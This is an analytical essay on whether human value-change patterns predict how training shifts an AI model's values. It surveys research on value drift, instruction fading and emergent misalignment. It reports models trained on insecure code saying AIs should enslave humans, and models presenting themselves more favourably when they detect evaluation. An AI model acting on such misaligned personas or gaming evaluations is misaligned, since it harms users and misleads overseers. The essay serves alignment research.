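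These findings don't necessarily conflict. Most of the traits in the newer study are ones companies already want in an assistant, such as honesty, fairness and privacy, while Schwartz's list includes power and hedonism. The training methods also differ. The value circle describes how values relate to each other, so it can't show which ones lead to harm. A developer can't assume that a more conformist assistant will be safer, since conformity could make it follow safety rules more strictly or give in more easily to a user's demands.

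### Reasoning before answering

A model's values can also appear to change without new training or a new target. *Do LLMs Have Values?* identifies three influences on the values a model expresses, which are its weights, the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning (the intermediate steps it writes out before answering). Reasoning and prompts can both adjust the more flexible values, and the framework reserves further training for values that are hard to change with either.

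If reasoning moves several values at once, a developer could easily mistake its effects for spillover. If a company trains its assistant to value conformity and turns on step-by-step reasoning in the same update, and the assistant then values stimulation less, either change could be the cause. To separate the two effects, the company would have to test the assistant from before and after the training, each with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

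In Bardi and Goodwin's effortful route, people change a value because they have to think about it. A person who thinks a value through may keep the new priority for weeks, but a model's weights stay the same when it reasons its way to a different answer. Its reasoning affects the next conversation only if the text carries over or someone trains the model on it.

### When training sets a model's values

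Companies usually train an assistant first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference optimisation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama and Qwen models repeatedly during this process. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. These stances are closer to attitudes than to broad values, so the study can't test the circle, but it does show when in training the stances change.

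Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, made it no more neutral and raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. The choice of dataset mattered a great deal, even though neither was meant to teach views on immigration.

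Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation rarely changes the values established by supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how three common algorithms, applied to a popular preference dataset, affected the probability of a supportive or neutral answer.

| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
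| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

They describe these changes as minimal, but some are larger than the 0.15 change they count as a real effect of Alpaca. "Rarely" seems too strong for the SimPO results. The three probabilities also have to add up to 1, so when support rises, at least one of the other two must fall. Centring has the same effect on human scores.

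The researchers attribute the smaller changes to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so the model gets little information about which values to favour. When they made a dataset in which the two answers differed in values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's values, and the result depended on the algorithm. How well a value lasts therefore depends partly on what the next dataset rewards. For example, a company that made its assistant more conformist could then run preference training on coding answers and lose little of the change, provided that the better and worse answers don't differ in conformity.

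A model's developers can also partly undo their own earlier training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows the model Olmo through its training. Two stages of supervised fine-tuning made it safer, and preference optimisation then made it less safe, which would look like a rebound on a graph.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* goes further and describes models as stubbornly regressing to built-in biases despite fine-tuning. Some of its evidence comes from the emoji task, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer. This shows that a model can have a stable tendency even when its answers vary. But the task doesn't track a model through training, so it isn't evidence that a trained value returned to its earlier level.

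### Instructions that wear off

Instructions can lose their effect even while they remain in place. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model playing the user. The scenarios set self-direction against security or universalism against power. After every turn, the researchers scored the assistant with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to detect values from a model's internal activity.

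Without steering, the assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the assistant and the user pushed towards different values, the side that matched this initial leaning usually prevailed, and effects that looked successful early in the conversation often faded or reversed.

Some fading occurred even when the researchers steered both the assistant and the user towards the less favoured value, security or power. For these conversations, the table shows how far the assistant's relative score moved between the first and last turns. Positive numbers mean a drift towards the favoured value, and the first column of numbers shows the drift without steering.

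| Model and intended value | No steering | Instruction | Instruction with reminders | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, power | +0.97 | +0.41 | +0.13 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, power | +0.51 | +1.15 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, power | −0.01 | +0.94 | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B, security | −0.87 | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, security | +0.33 | +1.25 | +1.04 | −0.48 |
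| Llama-3.1-70B, security | +0.50 | +0.89 | +0.92 | −0.14 |

Both Llama models drifted back towards the favoured value after an instruction, and drifted further than they did without one. Qwen did not show this pattern. Reminders, which the researchers inserted whenever another model judged that the assistant was straying, reduced the drift towards universalism but did little to reduce the Llama models' drift on security. Activation steering prevented the return in every case, but steering in certain directions made conversations less coherent.

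An instruction probably fades because it stays at the start of a growing conversation, while each new turn adds text that can influence the model differently. Activation steering applies the same adjustment whenever the model writes. The scores are differences between two opposing values, though, so they can't show whether security fell, self-direction rose or both.

### Is this the same as human rebound?

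The Ingrian Finns' values began to rebound within about two years of migration. AI models that return towards earlier behaviour follow a similar pattern over time, but mostly for other reasons.

A trained model doesn't drift back by itself, because its weights don't change until someone trains it again. If conformity falls after further training, the new examples may have rewarded something incompatible with it, or the training may have disturbed it by accident. Neither explanation requires a threat to pass or a conflict between values to become uncomfortable. Olmo's loss of safety during preference optimisation therefore resembles human rebound but has a different cause.

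The fading of an instruction's effect within a conversation has a closer human parallel. Bardi and Goodwin expect that when a cue makes a value more important to someone, the value will return to its earlier level because older associations are stronger. An instruction similarly competes with tendencies already in the model's weights, but it remains in the text the model reads, whereas the human cue usually disappears.

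Human research suggests checking values again after some time has passed, but because of these differences, the useful times to check a trained model are after each further round of training and late in long conversations. An informative experiment would be to train a model to value conformity, then train it on something unrelated, and measure all ten values after each stage. If self-direction fell in the first stage, the second measurement would show whether it recovers as conformity fades or whether the two values move independently.

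## Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

Developers often train a narrow behaviour without naming a value. Suppose the company trains its assistant only on conversations about expense claims, in which it always applies the rules to the letter. In the value circle model, this would count as a rise in conformity, and the other values would shift according to their positions relative to it. A rival account predicts that the assistant will take on the other traits of the kind of character who would handle expense claims that way.

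### How examples could change a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this account for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It has four steps:

1. A model first learns to predict text. Predicting what people in stories and forum threads will say requires some model of their goals and personalities, so it learns to imitate many characters.
2. Developers then train it to continue dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant.
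3. Each new training example is evidence about the Assistant. An answer that a careless character would give more often than a careful one makes the Assistant more like the careless character.
4. The character's other traits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

The third step resembles updating a probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance that character A gives this answer / chance that character B does)

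Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than careful, and that a malicious Assistant would put a security flaw in 80% of tasks and a careful one in 1%. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to 45%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, a malicious Assistant and a careful one would supply it equally often, so the odds would not change. Real training adjusts weights gradually and doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows why training on the same answer could have different side effects in different contexts.

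The traits need not be moral. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. They are unsure how fully the account explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known evidence is an experiment first released in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was only code with a security flaw, with no comment to warn the user. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

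They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in one it suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was only 6% on a broader set of 48.

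Three control groups help to explain the result:

- Models trained on secure versions of the code did not become similarly misaligned, so coding practice alone isn't the cause.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. This supports the idea that the apparent intention behind an answer matters.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.

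The character account gives at least a rough forecast here, but the value circle gives none, because writing flawed code doesn't clearly raise or lower any of the ten values.

The misalignment rate reached about 50% in GPT-4.1 but was much lower in weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But other training data can produce the effect in smaller models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on either bad medical advice or reckless sports advice, and to 35% after training on risky financial advice.

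Misalignment also depends on the format of the question. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences that another copy of the model had produced under instructions to be "evil and misaligned". The training data contained the numbers, such as 666, but not the instructions. The resulting model was most misaligned when questions had the same format as the training data. A thorough change of character should depend less on format.

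### Traits inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for signs of a character in GPT-4o's internal activity in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, which also made it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features, and selected 1,000 that had become more active after training. They then amplified each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

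The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other nine most powerful features concern sarcasm or satire.

Changes in the toxic-persona feature separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The feature was also an early warning sign, since it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

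Anthropic's persona vectors are steering directions for character traits. Developers can extract one automatically from a written description of a trait and use it to monitor or steer that trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting persona vectors, during training or afterwards, changes the level of emergent misalignment.

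These results show that a few directions can control a wide range of behaviour, but they don't by themselves show that the model is playing a character. Steering directions for separate values also overlap, so steering along one can change several behaviours without any inference about who is speaking.

### A character or a by-product of training?

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate two explanations of why narrow training changes a model's wider behaviour. On the "inference" account, training changes the model's representation of the speaker. On the "accumulation" account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

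Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers to read, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Differences in the model's activity therefore reflected the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four unrelated topics, so the model already represented something like recklessness in a general way.

In the main test, Nadaf blocked activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the same activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results favour the inference account, but blocking the activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it had nothing to generalise.

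Another result fits the character account less well. In the model Nadaf tested, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while training on the same code presented as educational led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o. Nadaf did find the expected difference between the two in the direction of the first training step, but it was small.

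Nadaf also measured how far that first step would push the model towards a harmful answer to each question, and this predicted the change after further training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of the correlation seems to reflect how easily answers to a given question move under any training, so it is weaker evidence about character than it looks.

### Models that don't fit one character

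If training selected a single malicious character, a model that behaves harmfully should also describe itself as harmful. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad answers. The researchers asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also asked each model 350 sensitive questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions got at least one harmful answer.

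| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The first group fits a consistent villain. The other three models behaved harmfully but always identified with the aligned system. A defender of the character account could argue that these three play a hypocrite, or someone who gives bad advice in good faith, and that may be true. But if any combination of traits counts as a character, no behavior could disprove the account, and it can't be used to forecast anything.

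Wang and colleagues also found that models misbehaved differently depending on their training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. The insecure-code model was more likely to mention a desire for control. No model's misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by amplifying any single feature, so training probably strengthens a mixture of traits.

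### Moral questionnaires after narrow training

Two studies come closer to measuring a whole set of values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave four models a moral questionnaire covering care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, both before and after training on insecure code. Care and fairness roughly resemble benevolence and universalism, while the other three are closer to the conservation values.

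Before training, the models rated care and fairness above authority and purity. In most of them, training raised the lower scores towards the top of the scale while care and fairness stayed high. Centring the scores would make care and fairness appear to have fallen, because the average rose. Costa and Vicente then asked three of the original models to play toxic characters, including a gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. These characters scored low on care and fairness, unlike any of the models trained on insecure code.

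Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training partly damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. When the models answered the questionnaire as 100 different people, harmful training made their answers more extreme and less consistent. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after harmful training and to 48% after training on secure code, so part of the change came from fine-tuning in general.

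Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave three sizes of GPT-4.1 a similar questionnaire covering six moral foundations. They scored answers from −0.5 (the side the original model favoured when describing itself) to +0.5 (the opposite side).

| Training data | Original model | After bad examples | After correct examples |
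|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivia questions | −0.17 | +0.09 | −0.30 |
| Insecure code | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

Training on wrong trivia answers moved the models, on average, towards the side opposite the one they originally favoured, and training on correct answers moved them back past where they had started. The effect was especially clear for care, but the questionnaire answers for equality and purity did not reverse. Training on insecure code shifted the average further towards the side the models originally favoured, which is broadly consistent with the high scores Costa and Vicente found. Wrong trivia and insecure code both made the models more harmful, so how harmfully a model behaves is a poor guide to its answers about values.

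### Narrow training on good behaviour

The character account should also apply to desirable traits. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B trained to be helpful but not safe. They trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of request, either harassment or illegal activity. Another model had written the safe answers while following one of four ethical codes, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans.

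The narrowly trained models became safer in general, including on kinds of request the researchers had removed from the training data. They also tended to agree with statements that matched their code. For example, the model trained on consequentialist answers to one kind of request agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with duty-based ones.

Wider safety alone would be weak evidence for a character, because a model that learns to refuse one kind of harmful request might just refuse more often. The matching ethical beliefs are harder to explain that way. However, the training answers may have included the code's own reasoning, and the model could then have learned those beliefs directly. Del Pinal and colleagues found that some codes spread better than others, and that a code's ranking could change between broad and narrow training.

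Anthropic uses similar reasoning when deciding how to train Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions. If Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the user, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. They therefore generally prefer to cultivate values and judgment, and to explain any rules they impose, though they keep firm rules where errors would have severe consequences. They present this as their current understanding and report no test of the example.

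Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), written by a contributor to OpenAI's Model Spec, agrees that case-by-case judgment is usually better. It describes general principles, operational policies and personality as three poles of alignment. If the character account is right, a developer can't treat these as separate choices, because training a model on a policy may also change its personality.

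### Preventing unwanted changes

The character account suggests that developers could change what a training example implies about the model without changing the answer. Marks and colleagues describe "inoculation prompting", in which developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. For the expense assistant, the prompt could state that this particular tool must apply the rules literally. A strict answer would then be evidence that the assistant follows instructions, not that it is rigid by nature.

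Mixing in good examples also helps prevent misalignment, but the amount needed varies. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. Further training can reverse the effect. About 35 training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from their insecure-code model, and training it on correct health advice worked almost as well.

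Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues concluded from tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that early stopping was unlikely to be a solution, because coding performance kept improving after misalignment began to grow. The best stopping point may therefore depend on the model, and developers would need to test several saved versions to find it.

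### Where the two forecasts differ

The two accounts often predict the same result. In ordinary writing, characters who insist on rules probably tend to value security and avoid risk, much as real people do. A model that adopted such a character would value security more and stimulation less, as the circle also predicts, so finding that pattern would not show which account was right.

A better test would train the same behaviour with different apparent motives. The assistant would follow expense rules to avoid blame in one set of examples, and to protect colleagues from unfair treatment in the other. The entries for the two characters below are plausible guesses, not findings.

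| Other value | Value circle, both sets | Character avoiding blame | Character protecting colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Stimulation | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Benevolence | About the same | Falls | Rises |
| Universalism | About the same | Falls | Rises |

If conformity rises equally in both models, the circle gives the same forecast for both, whatever angles researchers choose. A clear difference in benevolence between the models would be evidence against using the circle alone. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related prediction that misalignment should spread more when training shapes a disposition than when it only introduces wrong content.

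Researchers would have to specify the character in advance, because otherwise they could find one afterward to fit any result. They could ask the original model to answer a values questionnaire as someone who follows rules to avoid blame, and use those answers as the forecast. Costa and Vicente's work with toxic characters was an informal version of this test, and the forecast failed for care and fairness.

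The scores also need room to move. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports each kind of misbehaviour separately and divides its increase by the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If values are scored from 0 to 1, a rise in conformity from 0.60 to 0.80 and a rise in benevolence from 0.90 to 0.95 would both count as 0.5, because each covers half the remaining distance to 1. This measure would help with values that start near the top, as care and fairness did, but falls would need a different denominator.

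No published experiment appears to have measured all ten of Schwartz's values after narrow training. The moral questionnaires leave out openness to change, so they can't show whether a rise in authority comes with a fall in independence. Chen and Shen measured all ten values, but they trained models towards named values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) lowered each of the ten in turn by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, and the others moved by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. But its training examples explicitly kept the other nine values at their original ratings, so this doesn't show what would happen if developers trained one behaviour and left the rest of the character unspecified.

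## Whether the human pattern should carry over to AI systems

Until researchers measure all ten values after training that shifts one of them, forecasts for AI systems have to rely partly on argument. Arguments for applying the human findings are based on the text that models learn from or the tasks they perform. The objection is that models lack several of the causes of value change in people.

### The argument from human text

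The argument has four steps:

1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. That text reflects how human values fit together.
3. Training a model on one value works through what the model learned from the text.
4. Raising one value should therefore raise compatible values and lower conflicting ones.

Marks and colleagues defend a broader version of this, arguing that developers can usefully reason about the Assistant character in human terms, including when they consider what a training example teaches. For example, praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act.

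The human text that models learn from includes stories about machines, and Marks and colleagues report that internal features for chatbots and video-game characters are often active when an assistant talks to a user. A robot in a novel can follow rules without caring about tradition or safety. If training on conformity makes the Assistant more like that robot, predictions based on human data will be wrong about the side effects.

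Two findings seem to conflict on whether text carries the structure of values. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio found that similarity of meaning doesn't explain why people rate some pairs of values faster than others, which suggests that motives matter too. Yet Pellert and colleagues recovered much of the human pattern from the wording of a questionnaire alone.

The two studies used "meaning" differently. The Cardiff students rated how related two values were from 0 to 3, and they answered about a tenth of a second faster for each extra point. This rating doesn't record whether the values agree or clash, since "obedient" and "independent" clash but are closely related in meaning. An embedding draws on the many contexts in which people use words, including stories where someone gives up freedom for safety. Motives can leave traces in such text even if a simple rating of meaning misses them. The Cardiff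 study also explained the speed of one person's answers, while the other explained correlations between values across many people, so both findings can be true. But a model that learns the traces of motives in text has a record of human motives, which is not the same as having them.

The match between models and people is also imperfect in its details. In the embeddings, stimulation was much closer to hedonism than it is in human data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that in word-association tests, models' networks of words resembled people's overall but differed in local structure. According to the paper, people and models may give similar answers from different internal representations. These differences matter because spillover depends on exactly which values are linked.

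Another gap is that text mostly records which values go together, not what happens when one changes. Foad and colleagues found that people see little conflict between the changes in their own values, so they probably rarely write about it. A model could learn that conformist people value security without learning that people who become more conformist come to value security more. The argument doesn't require the model to learn the second pattern if training works by making the Assistant resemble a different kind of person.

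Some evidence suggests that training works through what a model already learned. According to Marks and colleagues, sparse autoencoders built for a model before its assistant training usually still work afterwards, so many of its internal representations survive. They caution that the surviving ones may simply be the easiest to find. Findings they cite also differ on how much later training adds. Models had difficulty learning encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues think reuse may weaken as companies do more of this later training, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less reliable during 2025.

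The last step is stronger than the others support. Even if training used the structure perfectly, so that compatible values gained more than conflicting ones, all the values could still rise. This would happen if the values' internal directions had a large part in common. If each of the last three steps has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole argument has only about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

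### Conflicts that come with the task

The other argument doesn't depend on human text. Schwartz observes that an action typically bears on more than one value, and any agent would face some of the resulting conflicts. For example, if a user asks the assistant to skip an approval step, it can't both comply and refuse.

In such cases a fall in one value is as certain as it is in a ranking. Suppose a test contains 100 requests where the assistant must either follow the usual procedure or try its own idea. If it follows the procedure 60 times before training and 80 times afterwards, it tries its own idea 40 times and then 20. But a good test of self-direction also includes situations such as writing a story, where following procedure costs nothing. If training changes only the forced choices, then:

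fall in self-direction = share of situations with a forced choice × extra share of those that conformity wins

If 30% of the situations force a choice, the fall is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The same assistant would show a fall of 0.20 on a test made up entirely of dilemmas. The argument therefore supports some compensatory change, but its size depends on the mix of tasks, which we can't learn from human psychology.

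This argument also doesn't explain why compatible values should rise, because no task forces an assistant that follows rules to also respect custom. Many apparent dilemmas also have a third option, such as asking for permission or complying while stating an objection.

An assistant's value conflicts may differ from a person's. An employee who refuses a boss's request is acting on self-direction. An assistant that refuses a harmful request is often following its developer's rules, so refusing may be the more conformist choice. Conformity includes both obeying rules and not upsetting people, and in this case the first favors refusing while the second favors complying. A developer would need to decide which of the two the training examples reward before making any forecast.

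### Does a model have the causes of human change?

Schwartz traces the ten values to three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. A model has no body or family, so only coordination has an obvious counterpart, since an assistant has to work with users and often with other programs. Whether the more immediate causes of value change carry over to models is a separate question.

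Bardi and colleagues expect people who repeatedly face the same conflict between two values to reduce the importance of one of them. Nothing comparable happens to a model in use, because its weights stay the same however many dilemmas it answers. Something functionally similar happens during training if some examples reward compliance and others reward independence in response to similar requests, because they push the same weights in opposite directions. The model may come to favour one value, or it may learn to comply with one sort of request and be independent with another, as people do.

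People have limited time, so an hour spent on achievement can't also go to helping a friend. A model has no comparable limit across conversations, because a company can run thousands of copies at once, and careful work for one user takes nothing from another. Within a single answer, however, a length limit can force some considerations out, as may have happened in Pan and colleagues' steering tests.

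**Self-image.** Rokeach thought people change when their values clash with how they see themselves. A model's representation of the Assistant plays a similar role to a self-image and can influence the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

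The pressure to be consistent seems to be weak or missing in AI systems. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Weckauff and colleagues' models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Contradictions like these would make Rokeach's students uncomfortable, but they can apparently persist in a model until someone trains them away.

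Social judgement has a closer counterpart in AI systems. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, so approval shapes the weights directly. Models also seem to respond to being judged during a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models described themselves in more socially desirable ways as they answered more questionnaire items. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. Salecha and colleagues attribute it to models detecting that they are being evaluated. This is partly a measurement problem for developers, because an assistant might appear to have become more conformist only when it is being tested.

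**New surroundings.** A new prompt or user can change an assistant's behaviour at once, much as a cue does in the automatic route that Bardi and Goodwin describe. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that emotional conversations can move a model's activity away from its usual Assistant-like state. Migrants can also adapt over months to new opportunities, but a model with fixed weights can't make that kind of lasting change unless developers retrain it on what happened in the new setting.

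A model might imitate the human pattern even if it lacks the causes that produce it in people. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", though it has no biology and only learned from people who do. An assistant could similarly link conformity with caution without ever having been afraid. Imitation is a better reason to expect a model's values to shift in the same direction as a person's than to expect the shift to last as long, because the duration in humans depends on threats passing, cues returning and conflicts wearing people down.

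### One forecast for many methods

The value circle gives the same forecast whether a developer uses instructions, fine-tuning or steering, because the forecast depends only on which value changed and by how much. That is a weakness if methods that raise a value by the same amount have different side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues found such a difference between steering directions taken from differences in model activity and directions optimised on behaviour. They found the same difference using moral foundations theory, which has no circle, so it isn't specific to Schwartz's circle. Chen and Shen also report different amounts of coupling between values at similar gains, but this is weaker evidence because their scores are close to chance.

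A defender of the human forecast can reply that the method of changing a value matters in people too. Writing an essay about why classmates hold a value, being primed with one and moving abroad have different effects, but these differences aren't usually taken as a reason to reject the value circle. The forecast might apply only to methods that work through the AI model's existing representation of values, which would exclude shortcuts found by optimisation.

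The reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast less useful. Researchers would have to say in advance which methods qualify, or they could excuse any failed prediction by saying that the method must have found a shortcut. Nobody has yet shown whether ordinary fine-tuning, the method a company would probably use, qualifies. Researchers could instead keep the shape of the forecast and estimate the constant k separately for each method. For an optimised direction, k might be near zero. They would then take only the order of the values from human research and would have to get everything else from experiments on models.

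### Can human tests measure a model's values?

These forecasts need testing, but researchers disagree about whether tests designed for people work on models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and check questions using answers from a particular population, and the questions may not work the same way outside it. Models may also lack the trait being tested, because theories of personality describe beings with bodies and social lives.

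They propose testing for measurement invariance, which means that two respondents with the same true level of a trait should give the same pattern of answers, whatever group they belong to. A simple model of one answer is:

answer = baseline + loading × true level + error

Suppose a conformity question has a loading of 1 in people and 0.5 in a model. If conformity truly rises by 0.4 in both, the measured score will rise by 0.4 in people but only 0.2 in the model, so the model will seem to have changed half as much.

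*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that human questionnaires also fail strict versions of this test. In one analysis, an index of "emancipative" values, which concern freedom of choice and equality, lacked invariance across countries except for its pro-choice questions. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. Developers also need less than Sühr and colleagues ask for. To compare an assistant before and after training, they need questions that work the same way in both versions. They need invariance between models and people only if they want to use effect sizes from human studies.

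*MindShift* (2025) concludes that the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, is valid for language models. Prompting large Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models towards or away from a trait moved their scores in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The inventory's built-in check for inconsistent answers also identified untrustworthy profiles. This is useful evidence that scores respond to deliberate prompting, but a model that is good at playing a described character would also pass. It tells us less about what the scores mean when nobody is prompting for a trait.

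The most direct evidence against using human tests on AI models comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that mixes forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". People who agree more with forward items tend to agree less with reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81, meaning that models that agreed more with forward items also tended to agree more with reversed ones. Five models gave the same answer to every item.

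Meyer and colleagues calculate that a general lean towards one end of the scale accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but 9% to 16% of those between people. The lean was smaller in the commercial models but still present. Across a wider set of 29 tests, models appeared highly consistent when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but this consistency disappeared when the items were balanced. High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a test is valid when most of its items point the same way.

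The study covers personality and attitudes to risk, not values, and compares different models instead of one model before and after training. A stable lean would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but training for conformity might well make an assistant agree with more statements of every kind. Schwartz's questionnaires are vulnerable to this because they describe people who hold a value and never people who reject it. Balanced items can separate the two effects:

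value = midpoint + (forward average − reversed average) / 2

lean = (forward average + reversed average) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose an assistant rates actions that express self-direction at 3.6 out of 5 and actions that suppress it at 2.4. After training, it rates them at 4.2 and 3.0. A questionnaire with only the first kind of action would show self-direction rising by 0.6. The formulas show that self-direction stayed at 3.6 and the lean rose from 0 to 0.6. Centring would also remove the lean, but it would hide a real rise in every value. Chen and Shen's dataset has both kinds of action for each value, so it is a better starting point than a standard questionnaire. However, balancing doesn't remove the tendency to give socially desirable answers, because a model with that tendency will both endorse helping and reject cruelty.

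### Four forecasts for the conformity assistant

Suppose the company's training raises its assistant's conformity by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives four forecasts for three other values. The sizes are invented for illustration, apart from a rough calculation for the circle, which uses the cosine rule with ten equal steps and k = 0.5. For benevolence, the circle's forecast follows Maio and colleagues' prediction that unrelated values stay the same.

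| Forecast | Reason to expect it | Security | Self-direction | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value circle | Training works through the structure of human values | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Rise in all values | The values share a large common part inside the model | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Change of character | The assistant becomes like someone who follows rules to avoid blame | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
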